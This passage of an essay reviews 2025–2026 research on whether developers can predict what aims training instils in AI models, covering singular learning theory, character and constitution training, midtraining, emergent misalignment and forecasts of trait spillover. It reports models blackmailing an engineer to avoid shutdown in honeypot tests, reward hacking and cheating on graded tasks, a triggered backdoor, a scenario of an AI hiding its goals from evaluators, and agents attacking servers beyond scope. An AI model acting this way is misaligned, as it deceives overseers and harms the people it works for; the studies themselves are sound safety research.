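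To see how λ enters the posterior, note that a setting keeps a substantial weight only if its loss is within about 1/n of the solution's loss. The volume of such settings is roughly (1/n)^λ, whose logarithm is −λ log n. The log of the total weight around a solution is therefore about −nL − λ log n. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, subtract this quantity for a solution B from the same quantity for a solution A to obtain the log posterior odds of A over B:

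log odds ≈ n(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) log n

The formula holds under technical conditions and leaves out smaller terms. Its first term favors the solution with lower loss and grows in proportion to the amount of data. Its second term favors the simpler solution and grows much more slowly.

Suppose that n is 1,000,000 and that A is simpler by λ_B − λ_A = 5. The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8, so if the losses are equal, A is favored by 5 × 13.8, or about 69 nats (units of natural logarithm), which is odds of about 10³⁰ to 1. But B becomes more probable if its average loss is lower by more than 69 / 1,000,000, or about 0.00007. The losses would differ by that amount if A's loss were one nat higher than B's on 69 of the million examples and equal on the rest.

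With less data, the simpler solution A can be more probable even though B fits better. Suppose B's loss is 0.0001 lower than A's. At 100,000 examples, B gains 10 nats from its better fit, but A gains about 58 from its simplicity, so A is far more probable. At 1,000,000 examples, B gains 100 nats and A gains about 69, so B is more probable. The two gains are equal at about 670,000 examples, and around that point the posterior moves abruptly from A to B, which researchers call a phase transition.

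Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider a simple solution A with the wrong aim and a complex solution B with the right one. Even if B fits the data best, a Bayesian learner with too little data would end up with A. If the two have equal losses, λ determines which one the posterior favours, as Wang and Murfet explain. Because log n keeps growing, more data of the same kind would then only increase A's lead, so a developer would have to add examples on which the two solutions differ.

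Evaluating the formula for a real model is much harder. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes how researchers estimate λ around a solution that training has already reached. They run a noisy version of gradient descent that explores nearby settings and measure how much the loss rises on average. To keep the search close to the trained network, they use what *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) calls a soft localisation constraint. To compare two aims this way, a developer would need a trained network with each one. The coefficient also depends on the data, so an estimate from one dataset may not hold for another.

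### Does gradient descent behave like a Bayesian learner?

Nobody trains large networks by Bayesian learning, because it takes far too much computation. Gradient descent follows a single path from a single starting point, and it could stop at a solution with little posterior probability. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues therefore state the connection as a hypothesis that, as SGD takes more steps, it behaves like the posterior given more examples.

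Carroll and colleagues trained small transformers on a regression task. The networks first approached a general solution with a lower estimated λ and then settled on a memorised one with a higher λ, which is the order the hypothesis predicts.

There are also mathematical reasons to expect a resemblance. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives conditions under which SGD samples from a version of the posterior. The steps and batches must be small, the gradient noise must change slowly as the parameters change, and training must run long enough to reach equilibrium. Large training runs are not guaranteed to meet any of these conditions.

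Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studied how parameters move under gradient descent with added noise once the loss is already zero and the gradient no longer favours one solution over another. For example, with two parameters and a loss of x₁⁴x₂², the loss is zero along both axes, but λ is 1/2 along the x₁ axis and 1/4 along the x₂ axis. Larsson's calculation suggests that noise alone moves parameters along the x₁ axis until they meet the x₂ axis, where the solution is simpler and they become trapped. He finds the same tendency for a broad class of losses, with a pull that grows without bound near the simpler regions.

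This is the most direct theoretical support for the hypothesis, but it assumes that the noise is equally strong in all directions, which is not true of real SGD. It also requires a kind of smooth loss function that excludes some common neural networks. Larsson describes a candidate for the limiting behaviour but does not establish whether the process converges to it.

Other results show where the resemblance fails. In *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), Bayesian predictions agreed with networks trained by the common optimiser Adam, but only because the researchers had discarded the runs that got stuck in poor solutions. A developer who trains one very large model cannot discard most of the runs. In the Muon experiments, changing the optimiser changed which cue a network relied on, but the odds formula has no term for the optimiser. Even if the hypothesis is right about SGD, it may not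 be right about models trained with other optimisers.

### Reinforcement learning

Most of singular learning theory assumes that the data do not depend on the learner, but in reinforcement learning the model's actions determine what data it sees next. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to this case. It replaces the loss with regret, the gap between a policy's average reward and the highest average reward any policy could earn, and proves an analogous formula. The proof requires that no sequence of events can bring more reward than the best policy would earn on average from the same start. This condition holds in deterministic environments but can fail when outcomes depend on chance.

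They tested the idea on a simulated mouse that has to find cheese in a grid of 11 by 11 squares. In the main runs the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and at a random square in the rest. Training went through three stages:

| Stage | What the mouse does | Average estimate of λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | moves up or left at random | 28 |
| 2 | heads for the corner, passing through the cheese if it lies on the way | 126 |
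| 3 | goes straight to the cheese | 329 |

The averages come from 25 runs. Regret fell sharply at each change of stage while λ rose, as the theory predicts.

This is the closest thing here to a theory of goals, because the second and third stages look like different goals and λ puts them in order. A developer who stopped training during the second stage would have a mouse that seeks the corner, much like the CoinRun agent that ran to the right. If the cheese is always in the corner during training, the mouse never learns to look for it elsewhere. Elliott and colleagues suggest that the same bias could explain why reward models trained on human preferences pick up crude rules such as "longer answers are better".

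The theory predicted that there would be stages and that λ would rise, but not what the stages would be. The researchers identified the stages by watching the mouse. At some settings, the mouse skipped the second stage. The experiment also doesn't close the gap between Bayesian learning and gradient descent, and Elliott and colleagues call doing so an open challenge for reinforcement learning.

### What a developer can work out in advance

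The company in the earlier example trains an assistant on user ratings and wants it to pursue accuracy instead of approval. Before the main run, it can forecast the loss from smaller models and choose a learning rate that will be close to the best. Neither helps it make the assistant pursue accuracy. A scaling law predicts the loss of whichever solution training reaches, and the worked example shows that two solutions can differ in loss by only 0.00007.

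According to singular learning theory, if approval is the simpler aim, training favors accuracy only if an approval-seeking model's total extra loss on cases like the bad business plan, where the two aims call for different replies, outweighs its advantage in simplicity. So the company should look for such cases instead of collecting more ratings of ordinary answers, though common sense would have led to the same advice. The formula could also be used to calculate how many cases it needs, but only if the company knew λ for both aims, and the available method of estimating λ requires a network that has already been trained.

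The company also cannot use theory to tell from the data which aim the assistant would follow in a situation unlike any in training. The fourth step of Kosoy's argument, that no current theory predicts what objective a large model will learn, is therefore still correct.

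## How well do present methods instil the aims developers want?

Without a theory of training, developers write down the behaviour they want, train a model towards it, test the result and change the data when a test goes badly. This trial and error is consistent with Kosoy's argument if the results extend to the situations developers care about. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give mixed evidence on whether they do.

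### From a written target to a trained model

Some developers now publish their alignment targets. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior". Anthropic has a constitution (2026 version) for its Claude models. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) start from a breakdown of this constitution into 211 separate values. They observe that companies largely settle the design of such targets through internal philosophical discussion, and call for more experiments.

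A written specification can leave it unclear how a model should behave. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 user requests that force a trade-off between principles in such specifications. They found thousands of contradictions and ambiguities, and responses from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI models reflected different priorities in these cases. A theory of training would not help with these cases, because the developers have not yet decided what they want.

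Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback and two related methods, constitutional AI and character training, to instil chosen aims in a model. In constitutional AI, a language model does much of the judging by comparing responses with written principles. Character training is meant to give the model consistent traits across situations rather than separate rules.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, built a small version of such a process. Their constitution had five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer certain cheeses and favour America. They first fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on synthetic documents (texts written by another language model) that describe the rules in various settings. They then had it answer questions with the constitution in its instructions, kept the answers that complied, and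 fine-tuned it on them with the constitution removed, so that it would learn to give such answers without seeing the rules. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, with another language model grading each answer against the constitution.

The cheese and patriotism preferences can clearly be traced to the training, because the original model rarely chose the listed cheeses or the American company and the trained models almost always did. The trained models also cheated less than the original on one set of simple tasks with exploitable grading. But two of the three took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original in a test of autonomous behaviour, although avoiding harm was part of the constitution.

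### Teaching a model what to expect of an AI

Training on documents can also start earlier, during pretraining. Pretraining corpora contain a lot of web text about AI, including fiction and research on systems that deceive people or seize power. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such text affects how a model behaves when told it is an AI assistant. The study compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models whose training data differed only in what they contained about AI. One model had ordinary data, and another had data with most text about AI filtered out. The other two had ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

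The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or give it the AI's own goals and hide this from evaluators. The team had produced thousands of synthetic documents for each scenario in one part of the test and none for the rest. The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned action before any post-training.

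| Data about AI | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The last column shows that the good examples affected scenarios for which the team had written nothing. The effect persisted after both models went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with the good examples then picked the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model with ordinary data. The good examples lowered average scores on capability benchmarks by two to four percentage points. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of base training gave most of the benefit with about a tenth of the synthetic text.

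These numbers measure which of two actions a small model picks in a one-paragraph story, not what an agent does during a long task with real tools, which these models could not carry out. The post-training included no reinforcement learning, and the team had the resources for only one run of each kind.

The best evidence from commercial models comes from Anthropic. In 2025 the company reported that models from several developers, including its own, sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how they tried to train this behaviour out. They measured success with honeypots, test scenarios that offer a model a harmful way to reach its goal.

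Researchers first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined to do something harmful, in scenarios much like three honeypot tests. The average rate of misaligned behaviour on those tests fell only from 22% to 15%. They then produced new transcripts with an extra instruction to think carefully about the role of AI and to act openly and within the rules, and deleted the instruction before training. The assistant still declined every time, but now it tended to give ethical reasons. Training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

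A dataset that looked nothing like the tests did equally well with one twenty-eighth as much text. In it, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, so the assistant has no goal of its own at stake and takes no action. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. The rate was 19% when Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step of having Claude rewrite each response to fit the relevant part of the constitution.

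In other experiments the team trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, few of which resembled the tests. This training lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour, and the models continued to improve during it.

Anthropic's released models show why it matters which training data produced a good test score. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the honeypots, and the model's blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kind of training. Judged by the blackmail test alone, the two models would have seemed about equally safe.

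Chloe Li and colleagues reported a related success in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026). During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, they trained models on documents about a specification of the desired behaviour. They compared a specification that only listed rules with one that also explained the values behind the same rules. According to Khursheed and colleagues, models trained on the explanations were less likely to reinterpret a rule to justify breaking it. The documents also influenced what models learned from later fine-tuning data that was consistent with more than one motive.

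That last result bears directly on underdetermination. If documents can determine which of several motives a model learns from its training examples, developers can use them to choose between objectives that the examples alone leave open.

### When later training pulls the other way

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how robust this choice is. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages with one of two motives. A charter-following clerk picks a qualified crew with the fewest runs that year, while a profit-seeking clerk picks the cheapest crew. They midtrained some models on documents about charter-following clerks and others on documents about profit-seeking ones, then fine-tuned all of them on 8,192 assignments in which both motives pick the same crew.

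This repeats the bracket experiment in language models of up to 110 billion parameters. In the largest model, the documents largely determined which motive the model followed in new cases where the motives disagree. The model with charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model with profit documents picked the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

The team then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with examples that favoured the opposite motive. The charter model now followed the charter in only 13% of cases, and the profit model picked the cheapest crew in 46%. This is less strange than the 2% suggests, because the other 8,028 examples fit both motives equally well, and only the 164 gave any evidence during fine-tuning about which to prefer. Still, those 164 examples outweighed midtraining on 190 million tokens, and nobody could have calculated beforehand that they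 would weaken the charter motive so much more than the profit motive.

Asking the two charter models about the charter did not reveal the change. Both knew its clauses and endorsed it about equally often, though one now mostly ignored it when carrying out tasks. Kutasov and colleagues found a milder gap of this kind in Claude. Even Opus 4.5 answered questions about values differently depending on whether the question asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think.

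Training on documents also had less effect on rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated. In another experiment by Baines and colleagues, the fine-tuning demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. The largest model followed the other two in 53% of cases with training on the charter documents and in 19% without it. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the documents raised the rate only from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank further when the team removed worked examples of the two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions. In a second invented setting, a fictional version of the Python programming language, models followed the undemonstrated rules less and less as fine-tuning on the other rules continued.

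The kind of post-training mattered too. In one model, charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points with supervised fine-tuning on the ambiguous assignments, but by 8 with reinforcement learning on the same assignments and no written reasoning. Most of these results come from a single run in a simple invented world, and the team expects large companies to have better training methods. But real training commonly involves the conditions the team varied, such as a little conflicting data or a switch to reinforcement learning.

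Khursheed and colleagues tested their character-trained models more harshly with reinforcement learning that rewarded breaking the constitution. In one experiment, the models trained on programming tasks where they could cheat the automatic tests. This training raised the original gpt-oss-20b's cheating rate from 3% to 38% on a separate benchmark whose tasks can't be passed honestly. The character-trained models also learned to cheat, even though their constitution forbids gaming evaluations. The researchers then devoted about a quarter of each training step to conversations that rewarded following the constitution, including that rule, but this did not reduce the models' cheating.

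A second experiment rewarded models for answering harmful requests. Character training slowed the shift toward answering them but did not prevent it. The rules still appeared in the models' written reasoning, which usually concluded that the rule against harm did not cover the case at hand.

Some of the character survived. On text-only tasks unlike the programming ones, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model after the same training. The preference for certain cheeses mostly lasted, but the preference for America often faded. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that earlier teams saw values persist through reinforcement learning because their rewards did not favour the opposite behaviour. This explanation would reconcile their results with Anthropic's, since the later training in *Teaching Claude Why* rewarded harmlessness.

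The findings on the value of explanations are harder to reconcile. Khursheed and colleagues trained models on three versions of the constitution. One gave no reasons, one said that the rules bind the model because the constitution assigns them, and one derived the other rules from America's interests. The three versions led to very similar results, whereas Kutasov and Chloe Li both found that reasons help. National interest may be a poor reason for honesty, or reasons may matter less once training rewards conflicting behaviour. Khursheed and colleagues trained each version only once, in one model of modest size, so their result cannot settle the question.

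They also think that rewards opposed to a model's character may have contributed to recent incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although they noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. The explanation is conjecture, but the incident shows that a commercial model can recognise a limit and still cross it.

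### Side effects that nobody asked for

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that the training data do not cover. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write computer code with security vulnerabilities. The models then behaved badly in many areas unrelated to code, a result the team named emergent misalignment. In another experiment, the team trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. The model was broadly misaligned only when the trigger appeared, so a tester who did not know the trigger could miss the problem.

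Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, list this among several cases where the way models generalise surprised their field. They conclude that the field's ability to predict generalisation is lacking.

The effect also occurs when the training data is not code. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models from several families on unsafe medical advice, and the models also gave unsafe advice about subjects such as home repairs. Updating only the last three layers of a network partly remedied this. The network could still learn to give unsafe medical advice, but it gave less unsafe advice on other subjects. A second trait, excessive flattery, spread to new subjects about as strongly as the models had learned it, almost regardless of which layers were updated. A developer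 who tested the remedy only on unsafe advice would therefore not have learned that it does little for flattery.

One explanation, which Samuel Marks, Jack Lindsey and Chris Olah proposed in 2026, is that a language model learns to imitate many characters, or personas, during pretraining, and that post-training makes the model more likely to play some of them as the assistant. On this account, examples of insecure code are evidence that the assistant is the sort of character who would harm a user, and such a character would behave badly in other situations too. The same idea explains why training on documents about well-behaved AIs helps. But it explains too little for developers to rely on it. Tice and colleagues found that their documents about well-behaved AIs did not protect models against emergent misalignment.

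In Betley's experiments, somebody had to write the bad examples. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model can develop broad misbehaviour by itself through reward hacking, in which it earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Their models learned to do this in reinforcement learning environments of the kind Anthropic uses in production, and the misbehaviour spread beyond the tasks. Developers have good reason to worry about this, since a scoring error that nobody noticed is enough to cause it.

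However, the models that Khursheed and colleagues trained to cheat on programming tasks showed almost no flagrant misalignment of this sort, and took only slightly more harmful actions in a test of autonomous behaviour. The two teams used different models, tasks and earlier training, any of which could account for the difference in results. With a theory of the kind Kosoy wants, developers could identify which of these was responsible, and predict whether a flaw in a particular reward would cause only local problems or damage the model's behaviour in general.

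In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model can acquire another model's behavioural trait by training on sequences of numbers the other model generated. Reading the numbers would not reveal the trait to a developer. The successes described above all relied on text written by language models. Kutasov and colleagues, for example, trained Claude Sonnet 4 on advice that Claude had written. Checking such text for bad content is not enough to rule out that it passed on something unwanted, although Cloud's finding does not show that it did.

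Training on a good trait can also spill over into bad behaviour. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues reported in 2026, as Liu and colleagues recount, that models trained to be warmer and more empathetic became more likely to promote conspiracy theories and give problematic advice. This result is easy to explain in hindsight but was harder to predict. People who want to comfort someone often avoid contradicting them, and a model could learn that pattern from human writing. But people who care about someone also warn them against false cures, and a researcher who started from that observation would have predicted the opposite. Several teams now try to forecast such side effects before training, with moderate success.

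### Asking for the behaviour you do not want

Developers can limit some of this spread with inoculation prompting, which teams led by Daniel Tan and Nevan Wichers introduced in 2025. If a dataset contains insecure code that a company cannot easily remove, the company can add a line to each training prompt that explicitly asks for insecure code, then leave the line out when people use the model. Both teams found that this reduces emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues count it among the best current defences, along with direct changes to a model's internal activity.

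The inventors of this counterintuitive method suggest, plausibly, that it works because the added line makes the bad behaviour less surprising, so training changes the model less. Under the next-token loss, gradient descent raises the model's score for each token in the training data with a force proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave that token. If the request for insecure code raises p from 0.1 to 0.9, the force falls by a factor of nine. Because the model would already write insecure code when asked, the example does little to change how it behaves when nobody asks.

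In the kernel formula for very wide networks, an inoculating line reduces the error on the training example. It may also reduce K, the link between that example and other inputs, because a prompt that asks for insecure code differs from one that does not. To calculate how much misalignment would remain, a developer would need to know a large language model's K for every kind of question its users might ask.

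The inventors of inoculation prompting had a reason to expect it to work, though they did not deduce it from a theory. The reason gives the direction of the effect but not its size or the best wording. The same reasoning also works in reverse. When Kutasov and colleagues put an instruction to stop at nothing before well-behaved responses during training, misalignment fell further. Good behaviour is surprising after such an instruction, so training has to change the model more to produce it.

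In another case, the reasoning gave a wrong prediction. Arun Jose and Julian Stastny found in 2026 that documents presenting cheating as acceptable did not prevent emergent misalignment once a model had learned to cheat, as Khursheed and colleagues report. Because a request that makes cheating innocent does prevent it when placed in the prompt, the documents might have been expected to work too. A developer who relied on the general idea would have had no warning that they would fail.

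### Explanations that came after the failure

Anthropic's investigation of the blackmail shows how much a developer can learn without a theory. Kutasov and colleagues began with three possible causes. The safety training might have rewarded such behaviour by mistake. Other training, such as in programming, might have encouraged it as a side effect. Or the safety training might have had a gap, so that the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic stories.

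The researchers now mostly blame a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of the safety data for Claude 4 consisted of conversations without tools, while the blackmail scenarios had the model acting on its own with access to email. Several experiments are consistent with this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if its safety training were tied to that name. Stories about good AIs helped even though they did not resemble the tests. Misalignment also fell faster during reinforcement learning when the team added descriptions of tools to the safety conversations, even though the tools were of no use there. Reinforcement learning did not make the problem worse, which counts against the other two proposed causes.

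This is strong evidence for Christiano's side of the exchange. Without a theory of deep learning, Anthropic found a fault, worked out a likely cause, changed the training and released Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the same tests. But Anthropic diagnosed the fault only after it had built a model with it. Until then, it had assumed that safety training in conversation would carry over to a model that uses tools, because that training had been enough for earlier models, which people mostly used for conversation.

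The remedies are also partly unexplained. Kutasov and colleagues do not know why documents teach the constitution better than conversations do, or whether their stories work because the characters are psychologically healthy or just because they are kind. They write that these gaps limit how well they can predict the methods' behaviour in new settings. They also do not claim that the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encourage cheating, the situation in which Khursheed's models failed.

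Tice and colleagues also got puzzling results. Before post-training, the model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AIs was the worst of the four, but afterwards it was better than the model trained on ordinary data. Perhaps bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that has seen clear examples of it. The model given good examples became slightly worse during post-training, even though that stage included safety data. The team thinks this happened because the safety data dealt mainly with toxic or dangerous requests and the test with deception and the pursuit of power.

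Present methods work most reliably when developers demonstrate the behaviour they want and then use the model in similar situations. Liu and colleagues, for instance, trained four base models on one value at a time and consistently moved them towards it. With good explanations and varied data, the effect can carry over to very different situations, such as from giving advice to refusing blackmail. It lasts best when later training doesn't reward the opposite behaviour.

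A developer cannot easily check this last condition. Baines and colleagues knew which 164 examples contradicted the charter because they had added them. A company that trains a large model on millions of examples and many automatically scored tasks does not know which of its rewards favour something it never intended, and the charter model shows that a small share can be enough. Without a theory of training, the company can still search for such flaws and repair those it finds, but it cannot yet calculate how many it can safely miss.

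## Can the effects of training be predicted before it is run?

Kosoy's argument can be tested directly. A developer who understood how training produces its results could predict the effects of a training run, then run it and compare. In 2026 several teams tried to forecast the side effects of fine-tuning. Most of their forecasts were better than chance, but the most accurate ones relied on the results of other training runs.

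### Spillover among 24 traits

Hunter and colleagues made the broadest attempt. They picked 24 traits, including cooperation, spitefulness, power-seeking and a tendency to claim sentience, and strengthened one trait at a time in three models: Qwen3.5-9B, its base model, and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They did this in four ways: asking for the trait in a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation), putting eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning the model on 50 examples, and using reinforcement learning that rewarded the trait. Another language model then graded the altered model's answers on all 24 traits, with at least 100 test questions for each.

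The spillover from trait A to trait B is the change in B that follows when the team strengthens A:

S(A → B) = score of B after strengthening A − score of B before

The grades run from 0 to 100. The team converted them to a scale that stretches both ends, so that a rise from 90 to 96 counts about as much as a rise from 50 to 73. They then divided by the spread of B's scores to make the traits comparable. Spillover was typically about a quarter as large as the change in the trait the team was strengthening.

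The team scored each forecast by the rank correlation between predicted and measured spillover across all pairs of traits. A score of 1 means that the predicted and measured orders are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The table shows each kind of forecast's score for supervised fine-tuning.

| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
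| A system prompt asking the same model for the trait | 0.58 |
| The average effect of fine-tuning the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the trait on the same model | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's judgement | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on examples chosen to show no particular trait | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's forecast of its own changes | 0.24 |
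| The spillover in the opposite direction, from B to A | 0.18 |

If forecasts and results are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.71 between them means that the forecast picks the larger of two randomly chosen effects about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. At 0.58 the figure is about 70%, and at 0.35 it is about 62%.

The best forecast is itself a training experiment, so a developer could try a dataset on a small model before training a large one, much as developers already do to forecast the loss. But the team had only three models, one of them the base version of another, and trained all three on the same examples. Text written to show one trait usually shows others as well, as Hunter and colleagues point out, so some of the agreement between models may come from those other traits rather than from any regularity in how models learn.

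Of the good forecasts, the one made with a system prompt takes the least compute because it requires no training. However, a forecast that ignores which trait the developer is training did equally well, because fine-tuning moved each model in characteristic directions whatever the trait. The team calls this effect drift. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, tended to care less about the user, refuse fewer harmful requests and claim sentience more often. Its drift across the 24 traits had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the finished model and its base model. A plausible interpretation is that almost any fine-tuning undoes some of the earlier post-training. If so, much of what forecasters can predict about the effects of training on a new dataset depends little on what the dataset teaches.

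Eight examples in the prompt gave a good forecast for the base model (0.67) but a poor one for the finished Qwen model (0.16).

### Harmless traits that raise harmful ones

Some of the spillover would worry a developer. Fine-tuning a model to claim sentience raised its self-preservation by 1.10 on the standardised scale, the largest effect of this kind. Fine-tuning for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and punitiveness by 0.62. Fine-tuning for risk-seeking also raised harmful compliance, by 0.65. Training a model to reason from moral rules raised self-preservation by 0.57, and training it in virtue ethics raised spitefulness by 0.56. These numbers are averages over three models, and each trait rose in all three.

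The forecast based on human psychology was that training a model to be cooperative would reduce its compliance with harmful requests. Compliance rose instead, which is easy to explain afterwards. It is also surprising that training on virtue ethics increased spite. Part of the rise in compliance may be drift from fine-tuning itself, since fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on other traits also raised its compliance with harmful requests, by 0.56 on average.

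The team ran each combination of trait, method and model only once. In the bracket experiment, changing only the random seed could change which rule a network learned, so any one of these numbers might differ in a second run. The correlations in the table are more reliable because they summarise hundreds of pairs of traits. A single language model graded the answers, although a second one agreed closely with it on a sample of 1,200.

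A developer could try to find dangerous combinations by working backwards: train a model to be spiteful, see which harmless traits rise with the spite, and treat those traits with suspicion. This is the least accurate forecast in the table for supervised fine-tuning. It was much more accurate for reinforcement learning, with a correlation of 0.56, and nobody has explained the difference. Hunter and colleagues recommend that developers repeat their safety tests after any fine-tuning, however benign.

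### What the correlations mean for someone choosing values

A company that writes an alignment target may similarly want to know whether training a model to respect users' choices will make it less willing to tell them unpleasant truths. Liu and colleagues studied such effects for 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. They fine-tuned four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on one value at a time, using DPO in one set of runs and supervised fine-tuning in another. They then tested the models on 11,188 scenarios in which two values call for different actions.

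Suppose that the untrained model acts on value B in a fraction *a* of the relevant scenarios, and that after training on value A the fraction is *a′*. The effect of A on B is

G(A, B) = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the fraction rises, and (a′ − a) / a if it falls

If the fraction rises from 60% to 80%, training on A has closed half of the gap to 100%, and G is 0.5. If it falls from 60% to 30%, the model has lost half of its adherence to B, and G is −0.5.

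The team compared several ways to forecast G before training. One measured how similar the written descriptions of two values are, which is how some existing classifications of AI values group them. Another measured how similar the values' persona vectors are. To find a value's persona vector, the team had the base model write responses that support the value and responses that oppose it, then took the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two sets. This difference is a direction in the space of possible activity, and two values count as similar if their directions are close. Forecasts from the written descriptions had a rank correlation with G of 0.05, while the best forecasts from internal activity reached 0.45.

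By the same rough conversion as before, a forecast with a correlation of 0.05 picks the larger of two effects about 52% of the time, barely better than chance. So a committee that compares the wording of two principles learns almost nothing about how training on one will affect the other. A forecast with a correlation of 0.45 would be right about 65% of the time, which is good enough to decide which combinations to test first, but not to skip the tests. A rank correlation also measures only how well the forecast orders the effects, not how large they are or whether they are positive or negative.

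No forecast based on similarity could have reached 1, because A is as similar to B as B is to A, while training on A can affect B differently from how training on B affects A. Liu and colleagues estimated the ceiling for such forecasts at 0.89. Better measures of similarity could therefore raise the score from 0.45 towards 0.89, and a forecast that took direction into account could in principle go higher.

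They also tested whether the persona vectors help with several values at once. They trained 64 versions of an 8-billion-parameter model, each on a different set of six values. They then inserted a reply that violated those values into each model's conversation, as if the model had written it, to see whether the model would recover. Models recovered more often when the persona vectors within a set were similar, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the written descriptions was not significantly related to recovery. A company that can choose among values could use this result, but it cannot simply pick the most similar ones, because a set of near-duplicates would leave out much of what the company wants.

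The study covered only values that are easy to test. Liu and colleagues left out values whose presence nobody can judge from one exchange with a user, including those that matter only when a model has tools. They also left out values about not posing extreme risks, because models refused to write examples of the opposite. There are no forecasts for these values, which are the most relevant to the strong reading of Kosoy's argument.

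### A line between one subject and another

Mukherjee and colleagues, whose models' unsafe advice spread from medicine to other subjects, varied the training settings and compared how often each model gave unsafe advice inside and outside medicine. The two rates follow a curve when plotted as percentages, but fall close to a straight line after a probit transform.

The probit transform uses the standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The probit of a rate p, written Φ⁻¹(p), is the point on the horizontal axis that has a share p of the curve's area to its left. The probit of 50% is 0, that of about 84% is 1, and that of about 98% is 2. The transform therefore stretches differences near 0% and 100%, where a change of a few points is harder to achieve. The line is

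Φ⁻¹(rate outside the training subject) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate inside it)

where α is the intercept and β the slope.

Suppose, for example, that the intercept is 0 and that a model gives unsafe answers to 90% of medical questions after training. The probit of 90% is 1.28. With a slope of 0.63, the right-hand side is 0.63 × 1.28 = 0.81, which corresponds to an unsafe-answer rate of about 79% on the other subject. With a slope of 0.37, the right-hand side is 0.37 × 1.28 = 0.47, which corresponds to a rate of about 68%.

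The slopes in the example are real measurements of the spread from medical advice to home-repair advice when the team trained only the first three layers of each network (0.63) or only the last three (0.37). When they trained all the layers, five models from four families lay near one line for each pair of subjects. The learning rate, the amount of training and the strength of weight decay moved a model along the line but hardly changed the line itself. A developer who used those settings to reduce the spread of unsafe advice would mostly make the model learn less.

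Training only the last three layers gave a lower slope than training only the first three in all ten pairs of subjects, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within a single model. But a lower slope doesn't always mean less unsafe advice. In the example with an intercept of 0, if the rate on medical questions were 10%, the lower slope would give about 32% on the other subject and the higher one about 21%. The team therefore also compared pairs of runs that had learned the unsafe behaviour about equally well. Across all these pairs, training the last layers reduced unsafe advice on other subjects by a median of only 2 percentage points. Among pairs in which the model gave unsafe answers to at least half of the questions on the training subject, the median reduction was 28 points.

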